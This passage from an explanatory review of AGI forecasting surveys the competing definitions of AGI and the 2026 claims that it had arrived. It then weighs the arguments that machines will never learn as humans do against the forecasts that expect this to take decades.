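Forecasters also mean different things by AGI, which adds to the confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sets out eight definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A more demanding standard requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all intellectual tasks, including learning new skills. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, at 57%, with long-term memory a serious weakness. Some forecasters instead predict when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

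People who expect the same events can therefore give dates decades apart. The review gives the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because the computer scientist is describing what a machine can do in a laboratory and the economist is describing what happens in the economy.

The same thing happens with judgements about existing systems. Musser spoke to three researchers in September 2026 for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, even if they did many badly. He treats generality and skill as separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a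 truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn much better. Ben Goertzel, who ran the 2009 survey, finds that OpenAI's new model lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Bach's standard is the closest of the three to human learning, and today's systems are far from meeting it because developers train them on much of the internet.

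### The claims of September 2026

Goertzel had been using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing and then closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that companies use to train these models, said that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was his second such announcement of the year.

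Neither man gave a definition or a test. The AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own conference and journal, responded with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra with the tests researchers have proposed and starts from the position that none is generally accepted. The proposed tests include Turing's imitation game, the Nilsson employment test and the coffee test. More recently, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current methods, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

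Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. It almost completed a test of learning in unfamiliar game-like environments when it could keep its reasoning between steps, but the test's makers warned against taking that as proof of AGI. For some of the older tests, including Turing's, the society's only evidence came from earlier GPT models.

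Astra and its predecessors all count as AGI by Agüera y Arcas's standard. These scores don't establish that Astra meets OpenAI's charter definition, because 41% on office workflows is weak evidence that it outperforms people at most valuable work. They are even further from establishing that it meets the LEAP panel's stricter definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. So a panellist could accept everything OpenAI reported about Astra without changing a forecast of 2050.

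### Disagreement under a fixed definition

Forecasters would still disagree if the definitions were better. Everyone asked about HLMI in 2023 read the same definition. Even among those who were also asked the same form of the question, which was to name the year for a 50% chance, 15% answered seven years or less and 15% answered fifty years or more. Many of them did not realise how far apart they were. When Grace's team asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

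Experts' estimates vary widely even when the question is much more precise. In 2025 the LEAP experts estimated the chance that, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous questions in mathematics. A quarter of them gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. In September 2026, within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The company said it had generated the proof with an internal model more capable than Astra, then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society noted at the time that the proof still needed independent scrutiny. If the proof holds up, AI will have solved one of the problems about fourteen years before the question's deadline.

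## The case that machines will never simulate human learning

Nobody recorded why 41% of the Dartmouth voters answered "never", but philosophers and computer scientists have published several arguments for that answer. These arguments are based on features of machines or minds that more time, money and ingenuity could not change.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The computer scientist Peter Denning, in *Turing's Mistake* (2026), bases his case on tacit knowledge, meaning what people know but cannot express in words or symbols. His publisher, Taylor & Francis, lists five kinds in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can play beautifully but can't tell a pupil how to do it. In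 outline, Denning's argument runs:

1. Computers can work only on data and instructions that have an encoded, physical form.
2. Tacit knowledge resists encoding, because people can't explain it and don't know how their bodies hold it.
3. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
4. So computers will never have human-level intelligence.

Denning's evidence includes Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database of facts. After forty years, the database had 25 million entries. Denning notes that even these did not give expert systems, which are programs meant to do a specialist's work, enough background knowledge to be experts.

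The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when most AI researchers were trying to program intelligence as explicit rules. He argued that intelligent behaviour depends on having a body, being in a situation and having human needs, and that people manage it without following rules. Teaching notes from the University of Houston, *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), trace the view he opposed back to Plato, who thought that people who can't state the rules they live by must still have them unconsciously. In a lecture there the same week, Dreyfus (1998) described how learners stop relying on rules as they improve, so that a proficient driver, for example, can tell "by the seat of your pants" that the car is going too fast on a slip road.

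*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, describes two opposed visions of the computer from the early 1950s. One was to model the mind's symbols, and the other was to model the brain. The second led to neural networks, an alternative to rules written by people. In 1992 the brothers observed that programming a computer to be intelligent no longer required a theory of the skill in question, because the programmer could write an algorithm that "enables the computer to acquire skill."

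This undermines the second step of Denning's argument. Nobody can write down rules that reliably distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. But in 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the speakers at AI@50, and two colleagues used labelled examples to train a network to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Training physically encoded the skill in the network's weights, although no person ever stated it. Denning's word "encoding" covers both a person writing knowledge down as statements and a training process storing it as numbers. Cyc is evidence only that writing knowledge down as statements doesn't work.

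Denning accepts part of this, since he expects neural networks to form a machine tacit knowledge that people cannot read, just as machines cannot read ours. His remaining claim is that the machine's version will always differ from the human one. He supports this by arguing that the assumptions that give a conversation its context rest on earlier conversations, which rest on others, in a pattern that is "endless and fractal". But people don't trace that pattern to its end either. They get by with a finite brain and upbringing, so the regress alone can't explain why a machine would fail.

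The argument is stronger for skills that leave few records to learn from. A recording of a violinist preserves the sound, but not the pressure of the bow or the feel of the string. Engineers might have to build robots with a good sense of touch and let them practise for years. That could take decades, but it doesn't mean machines will never learn such skills.

Hubert Dreyfus himself didn't conclude that networks would succeed. Any two things are similar in indefinitely many ways, so a network that learns from examples needs something to steer it towards the similarities that matter to people. He thought people's bodies and needs do this for them. The best-known attempt to prove mathematically that machines can't learn to behave like people also depends on what a learner can assume about its examples.

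### A proof that learning from examples is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume that human thought is a form of computation, which Denning denies. On that assumption, a program that behaves like a person exists in principle, but they argue that nobody could find it through machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

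They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. The engineer can collect examples that pair a situation with something a person might do in it, all coded as strings of 0s and 1s. The data contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The goal is a program A, no longer than a set length, that meets this condition for situations s of length n:

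Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set a person might show in situation s. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show ten of them in that situation. A random choice is then human-like 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program must beat 1% by a margin, ε(n), where n is the length of the situation. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

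Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their "Ingenia theorem" is that it is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. For an input of length n = 100, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰. Like most results of this kind, the theorem relies on a widely believed but unproven assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution.

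The proof works by contradiction. It starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. You receive samples, each a string with a 0 or 1 attached, and have to determine which of two cases is true: either some short, fast program predicts the attached digit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

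Now suppose some method solved AI-by-Learning quickly. You could give it the Perfect-vs-Chance samples, treating the strings as situations and the digits as behaviours. You would run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best. If that program beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it didn't, there is almost certainly none. So the method would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out.

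Van Rooij and colleagues consider it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys" and say rigorous tests will show them to be wrong in exponentially many situations. Building a mind one ability at a time wouldn't help, because if engineers could quickly make the parts and fit them together, they would have a fast solution to the whole problem.

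Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the step that substitutes Perfect-vs-Chance samples for human behaviour. Those samples can follow any pattern that a fast procedure could generate. Human behaviour is far more regular. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the samples in the proof, so there would be no contradiction. The proof shows only that no method can learn every pattern quickly, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

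Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" to show that the proof must contain an error. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that machines can't learn to label the photographs that Hinton's network learned to label. It would even show that they can't learn to tell darker-than-average pictures from brighter ones, which is trivially easy.

Mathematical research is a parallel case. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), finding proofs is provably hard in general, but that result covers an infinite collection of problems. Automated theorem provers still settled some open questions, and AI systems have since settled much more famous ones.

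Defenders of the theorem might reply that human behaviour is close to arbitrary. As van Rooij and colleagues point out, a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm. That includes encryption, whose output is designed to look random. Guerzhoy answers that if the examples include the working on paper, the learner's task may become much easier. If they leave it out, the task becomes unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key that the learner has never seen, which people couldn't do either.

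A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. Dreyfus thought networks would need this steering. No bias suits every pattern, but the right one can make a particular pattern easy to learn, as happened with networks designed for images. The proof would have to show that no method has a bias suited to human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that such a method exists, and agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

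Children also pose a difficulty for the theorem's broad interpretation, because they learn to behave like people from a few years of examples, helped by biases that evolution gave them. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) applies a similar point to evolution. If no physical process could feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, our existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident, unless the unproven assumption behind such arguments is false. But evolution had billions of years, so its success doesn't show that engineers will succeed soon.

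*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, also published Guerzhoy's objection in 2026. Van Rooij's team doesn't appear to have answered it in print. In Radboud University's 2026 press release *Research based on artificial intelligence models will never be an adequate substitute*, which was about another article, van Rooij and Guest maintained that AI models cannot stand in for human thought in psychological research.

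### Gödel's theorem and complex systems

Two other arguments use mathematics in a more general way. The older one starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any fixed set of formal rules that is rich enough for arithmetic and never leads to a contradiction, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that this separates people from computers. A computer follows fixed rules, so there is some true statement it can't prove, but a human mathematician can see that the statement is true. They concluded that the mathematician must be doing something that no computer can. According to Guerzhoy, Penrose thinks that human thought may still be computation in some sense, but of a kind beyond any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

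The usual reply is that mathematicians can see this only if they know that the rules never lead to a contradiction. Nobody could check that for rules as complicated as those of a whole mind, and people often contradict themselves. A computer can also prove that if its rules are consistent, the statement is true, which may be all the mathematician can prove. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) reports that Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman were among those who worried that such arguments assume people are infallible. It offers a new theorem intended to avoid that assumption. Even if Penrose were right, his argument concerns a special kind of mathematical insight, and it isn't clear why a machine would need that insight to learn to cook or drive.

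Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue instead from the complexity of the brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument step by step. Its core is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
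3. The brain is a complex system, and mathematics cannot predict complex systems accurately.
4. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to describe a system whose behaviour depends on its long history, not just on the last step or two, and about which averaging over many observations loses information. They conclude that no statistical model can fit such a system well enough to predict what it will do.

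Rapaport objects that they write only of "any known type of mathematical model". To justify "impossible", they would have to show that nobody could ever devise another type, and they don't. He adds that the complex-systems specialists they cite say such systems can be understood and are "algorithmic".

He also objects to the first premise. A machine could do what people do without copying how they do it, and it wouldn't have to do it perfectly. A self-driving car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement, even though neither the car nor its designers could predict traffic exactly. There is also no standard human brain to copy. Human abilities vary, and a machine's abilities would only have to fall within the human range.

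Landgrebe and Smith also make the more testable claim that mastery of language, which they consider both necessary and sufficient for AGI, is out of reach for machines. One reason they give is that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". This is hard to combine with the Ingenia theorem, in which the engineer has such a distribution and a suitable program is certain to exist. If Landgrebe and Smith are right about language, the theorem starts from a false assumption, though one that van Rooij and colleagues make to help the engineer.

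### Whether there is anything to forecast

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the question of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, rather than answering "never", because they think its arrival is too poorly defined to forecast. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) write that the term lacks a precise meaning and "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology". They point out that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no short definition of it, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

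They also think the vagueness is useful to the people who promote the term, because it helps companies attract investment and avoid accountability. They go further in their book *The AI Con* (2025), calling "AI" itself a marketing term that doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies (quoted in Voices of VR, 2026).

Their complaint about definitions is fair when an executive announces AGI without giving a test, as Brockman and Huang did in September 2026. It's much weaker against the AI Impacts surveys and the LEAP panel, which define the event by what machines would have to do and, in LEAP's case, at what cost, though people may still interpret those definitions differently. A term with vague boundaries can also have clear cases. In a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker about superintelligence, Aaronson said he couldn't give necessary and sufficient conditions for it, but that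 some things an AI could do would convince him it had arrived.

Loose definitions can also mislead people who argue for "never". An essayist at The Hinternet who had argued that AGI is impossible later admitted to having changed the definition partway through. The essay first defined AGI as a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, then dropped the word "intellectual". One of its examples was small boys who say "bow" instead of "cow" to tease their mother.

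### Ability and understanding

Some of these arguments combine claims about what machines can do with claims about what goes on inside them. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, is the standard way to separate the two. Searle imagines himself in a room, answering written questions in Chinese by following a rule book for manipulating the symbols. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Others reply that the whole system might understand even if the man in it doesn't. The thought experiment assumes that the room gives excellent answers, so it can't show that a machine would fail to give them.

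Denning makes several remarks of this kind. He says that language models manipulate words without knowing what they mean, and that a robot violinist could not grasp how a musician feels when playing. Both claims could be true of a machine that learned the violin as quickly as a gifted child and played it just as well. They would matter to someone at Dartmouth who counted feelings as part of intelligence, but they give no reason to expect a machine to learn badly.

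If a lack of understanding would cause mistakes, then the claim that machines don't understand is also a claim about what they can do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argues that human-level language requires an internal model of how the world works, and that language models don't have one. A system without such a model should make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, which researchers can test. Guerzhoy points out that a large enough neural network can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the question is whether it can learn the right ones from text.

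He finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments begin as claims about what machines can never compute or represent, but end up as claims about what language models can learn from a feasible amount of data. Such a limit would depend on the learning method and the data, both of which can change.

### What each argument would rule out

If one of these arguments is sound, there should be something machines never manage to do. The table lists what that would be for each argument and how far existing systems have got with it.

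| Argument | What machines could never do | What existing systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (Denning, Dreyfus) | Acquire skills that nobody can put into words | Recognise objects in photographs and write fluent prose without anyone having stated the rules |
| Intractability (van Rooij and colleagues) | Learn human behaviour from examples, even slightly better than chance, as situations become more complex | Predict human writing far better than chance |
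| Gödel's theorem (Lucas, Penrose) | See the truth of statements that their own rules cannot prove | Prove difficult theorems, but from accepted axioms, which the argument allows |
| Complex systems (Landgrebe and Smith) | Emulate a human brain accurately, or master language | Converse fluently without emulating a brain |
| No definite meaning (Bender and Hanna) | Nothing in particular | Not applicable |
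| Chinese room (Searle) | Understand anything merely by running a program | No test of behaviour could settle this |

People can dispute whether fluent conversation counts as mastery of language, and whether writing good prose draws on the cultural knowledge that Denning has in mind. In both cases, a critic can point to mistakes that machines still make. But to show that machines will never simulate human learning, those mistakes would have to be ones that more training or a better method could never remove, and neither book's argument shows that they are.

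The intractability theorem looks the easiest to check, because it sets such a low bar. A language model predicting the next fragment of a text that a person wrote chooses among many thousands of possible fragments, and it is often right, while a random guess almost never would be. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that this is only one narrow kind of behaviour, and that their theorem is about what happens as situations grow longer without limit. No finite list of successes can refute a claim like that. But the theorem gives no length at which learning has to fail, so it can't rule out a machine that handles situations as long and complicated as the ones people face. Gwern, an essayist who writes on AI, criticises complexity arguments in general for ignoring constant factors and additional resources.

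## The case that it will take decades

Most people with long timelines accept that a machine could in principle learn as people do. Their arguments are about how much work remains and how fast it can go. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), published in spring 2025, is the fullest recent statement of this view. Ege Erdil, a forecaster who had worked at the research group Epoch AI, gave even odds that AI would fully automate remote work within about twenty years, and a 30% chance that it would do so within ten. Remote work means anything people can do for an employer through a computer, so the forecast leaves out physical jobs. Erdil still expected AI to bring explosive economic growth eventually, and that spring he was helping to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work.

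### Skills that evolution refined

Computers can often easily do tasks that people find hard, such as long division, but engineers struggle to build a machine that can cross a cluttered room as well as a toddler can. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The usual explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while there has been almost no time for an ability to do arithmetic to evolve.

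In a podcast for Epoch AI, Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett used this to guess which skills will take longest to build. If natural selection has worked on a skill for long enough, nearly everyone should have it to a similar degree. So where people differ little, the human brain is probably already very efficient and hard for a machine to match. People differ widely at chess, where computers needed roughly 100,000 times more computing power to get from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so such a wide gap between players suggests that evolution never tuned the brain for chess. Almost everybody can use a fork or assemble flat-pack furniture, so by this reasoning those skills should take longer to build.

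Erdil thinks the skills that matter most to the economy are of this ordinary kind: keeping track of a goal, changing a plan when circumstances change, and doing simple things competently. People admire rarer skills such as mathematics and overlook these because everyone has them. His example was Anthropic's model Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red in early 2025. Claude could probably have told a player how to get out of Mount Moon, a cave in the game, because the internet is full of guides, but it was stuck there for days when it played. When Erdil described this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Patel replied that the model only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, and Erdil questioned whether that was easy.

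Erdil describes the link between evolution and difficulty as a tendency with counterexamples, and language seems to be a big one. Nearly everyone learns to speak fluently, yet computers could write fluent prose before they could reliably find their way around a website. Language may be a special case, because it is much younger than walking and people have left an enormous written record of it. That would mean the supply of examples matters as well as the age of the skill, and developers can collect more examples. People may also differ little at using a fork because it is easy to do well enough.

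### Counting the abilities still missing

Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Erdil, told Patel that over about ten years, developers had increased the computation used to train the largest systems by nine or ten orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. AI had gained perhaps three big abilities in that time, about one for every three orders of magnitude: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning, including code and mathematics. Besiroglu thought remote work might also require staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and combining text with images and sound as a person does. But he saw room for only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power stations and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

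At the old rate, that growth in computing power would produce one more big ability, and Besiroglu had named three that might be missing. Computing power could still grow afterwards, but only about as fast as chips improved and the economy expanded, so the last abilities might take a long time. The weak point of this argument is the counting, because someone else could divide the past decade into two advances or ten, and several missing abilities might have the same solution.

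Patel objected that developers had taught language models to reason by adding only about 1% to the computation they had already used, and asked why teaching them to use a computer for days at a time should take any more. Besiroglu answered that reasoning seemed to take so little only because of everything developers had built first, and that the problem would have looked insurmountable in 2015. Erdil pointed to AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself chess and Go. It also looked like a foundation for much more, but the approach didn't work very well when people tried it on mathematics. The example shows that an impressive foundation can fail to extend to other problems, but not whether language models will fail in the same way.

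The tasks that AI can do may be only a small part of a job. Erdil expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but pointed out that booking takes up little of a travel agent's time. Patel thought the rest of the work must consist of similar steps. Erdil said everything people do also consists of body movements, and the difficulty lies in combining them. The two sides still disagree about how hard that is. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between tidy test problems and messy real work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

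### How Erdil arrived at a date

None of these arguments produces a year. Erdil got his mainly from money:

1. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home.
2. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.
3. He assumed that AI would have automated remote work when the industry's revenue reached that level, and used Nvidia's revenue to measure progress.
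4. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would get there in seven or eight years.

But since early 2023 Nvidia's growth had been closer to linear, with annual revenue rising by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thought this far too pessimistic and assumed something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent for a slowdown was the combined revenue of internet companies, which doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

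Erdil says that the figure of 30% affects the date but not the conclusion, because any slowdown would lead to a forecast of decades. Simple arithmetic suggests otherwise. Suppose that revenue has to double seven times and that the first doubling takes a year:

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
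| 30% | 26 years |

A mild slowdown adds only a few years, so the forecast of decades depends on a sharp one. Revenue is also an indirect measure of AI's abilities, and would understate them if businesses were slow to buy AI or if competition pushed prices so low that AI did all remote work for much less than $20 trillion.

Erdil's own forecasts have moved a long way:

| When he gave it | What he was forecasting | Median |
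|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI able to do any job that people could in principle do remotely | 40 years, or about 2063 |
| Early 2025, with Barnett | The same | 30 years, or about 2055 |
| April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

He told Barnett that he had shortened his forecast from forty years to thirty mainly because of revenue. In 2023 he had thought the leading laboratories might need ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year, but by early 2025 he found OpenAI's own forecast of $100 billion by 2029 plausible. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about half the time he had expected, but that changed his mind less because mathematicians' work is such a small part of the economy.

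Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way". If new evidence keeps moving a forecast in the same direction, the forecaster should probably have moved it further at the start. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias. That was reasonable at the time, but it is a harder answer to give now that he has moved his date earlier again.

By November 2026 Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's new median for "full automation" is 2040, but doesn't say whether the term includes physical work. If it does, Erdil's forecast has moved by more than the five years in the table. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. He expects that in 2027 robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI will be able to beat any video game on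 the online store Steam. The forecast about games is for less than three years after April 2025, when he told Patel that AI still seemed "very far" from being able to play an unfamiliar game from Steam, and Besiroglu said that finishing one would substantially change his views.

### Dates from computing power

An older way to forecast when a human-level system will arrive is to estimate how much computation it would take to train one and how quickly that computation is getting cheaper. The forecast is the first year in which somebody could afford it.

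Suppose that training would take 10³² arithmetic operations and that a dollar buys 10¹⁹. Training would then cost $10 trillion. If the richest developer will spend at most $10 billion, the price has to fall by a factor of a thousand. Suppose also that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, and that better training methods halve the computation needed over the same period. The price then falls by a factor of four every two years, or about a thousand in ten years. Each thousandfold error in the estimate of operations moves the date by a decade, so if training actually takes 10³⁵ operations, the wait is twenty years.

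In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast of this kind, predicting when AI would become transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she used biology to estimate a range. The low end was the computation one human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, assuming 10¹⁵ a second for thirty years. The high end was all the computation animals' nervous systems have done in the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. At the pace in the example above, reaching the high figure would take almost sixty years longer than reaching the low one. Developers have already trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the results still didn't learn as a child does, so that much computation is clearly not enough with the methods they used.

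Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared Cotra's results with those of the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be within reach by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. When the institute replaced some of the model's inputs with the superforecasters' answers from the tournament but kept Cotra's estimate of how much computation was necessary, the chances fell to about 3%, 20% and 61%.

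In 2020, Cotra made the most prominent forecast of transformative AI based on computing power, and her own median was 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation.

She had acknowledged that the method probably gives too high a chance for the next few years, because developers also need data and time for testing. It probably gives too low a chance for the distant future, because by then researchers may have found a completely different route. She wasn't sure which error would be larger between ten and fifty years ahead, so she used the model's output as a rough estimate for that period. The model's estimates are also of little use to someone who thinks present methods lack an essential idea, because affordable computation doesn't supply one.

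Erdil does a similar calculation for running AI instead of training it. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, they matched four million brains. On current price trends, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations by 2045. Spending $10 trillion a year would then provide 10²⁶ operations a second, about ten times as many as all human brains together. Erdil treats 2045 as a reasonable default date for AI's work to overtake people's in economic importance.

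That date depends on how fast the supply of chips grows. The 2024 total has to double eleven times to match eight billion brains, which would happen at the end of 2035 if it doubles every year, or at the end of 2046 if it doubles every two years.

The calculation also assumes that AI will need about as much computation as a person to do the same work. Erdil argues that computers' advantage over people shrinks as the work becomes more like an ordinary job. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the many-step research done by OpenAI's Deep Research tool. He adds that in early 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each top-end Nvidia chip, roughly the same as world output per person. But he accepts that this could change, because a developer can train a model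 once and then run any number of copies, and businesses would use them to replace the most productive workers first.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect change to take decades, but their reasons have little to do with how hard the technology is to build. In a 2025 essay, they compare AI to electricity and describe four stages of change: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can go only so fast. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In a guide to the essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly, and that they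 expect slow change "not because capabilities will hit a wall".

Narayanan gave the current version of the argument in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that people deploying AI cite reliability as their main concern. An AI system that gets 70% of tasks right might always succeed at the same 70%, so a business can hand those tasks over. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten at any task, so someone has to check everything. The standard tests that Narayanan's team examined give both kinds of system the same score. The team measured reliability separately and found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy had risen sharply.

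He also uses software engineering to show how much of a job can remain after AI speeds up its most visible part. By his estimate, writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, installing and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made the coding instantaneous and nothing else changed, a project would still take two thirds as long. This resembles Erdil's point about travel agents, but Narayanan draws a different conclusion. He expects people to remain in control of machines that do most of the labor, as crane operators do. He points out that machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed fairly stable.

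AI got better at translation without putting most translators out of work, but such evidence about employment can't settle when machines will match people. Narayanan even agrees with one version of the claim that AGI has already arrived. He thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement, as businesses and governments remove the obstacles to using them. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise warns that AI able to automate most mental work may exist for a considerable time before the automation happens. So a person could accept nearly everything Narayanan says about adoption and still expect a machine that learns like a human in 2028.

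In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that AI has used up the easy gains from the internet and must now learn by doing. Much of what a doctor or lawyer knows isn't written down, so a system can learn it only in real workplaces, and it can't enter those faster than people allow. A company developing self-driving cars, for example, needs experience on real roads to make them safe, but can't responsibly release them where they are unsafe. If most human skills are like driving, slow adoption also slows AI's improvement. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* frames the disagreement with the question "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?"

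Developers can get around this limit by building simulations, paying experts to demonstrate their work, or having AI practise on tasks whose results a computer can check. They can also copy what one self-driving car learns to every other car, whereas each human driver has to learn from scratch. These methods should work better for software than for nursing, where mistakes hurt people and the results may take months to appear.

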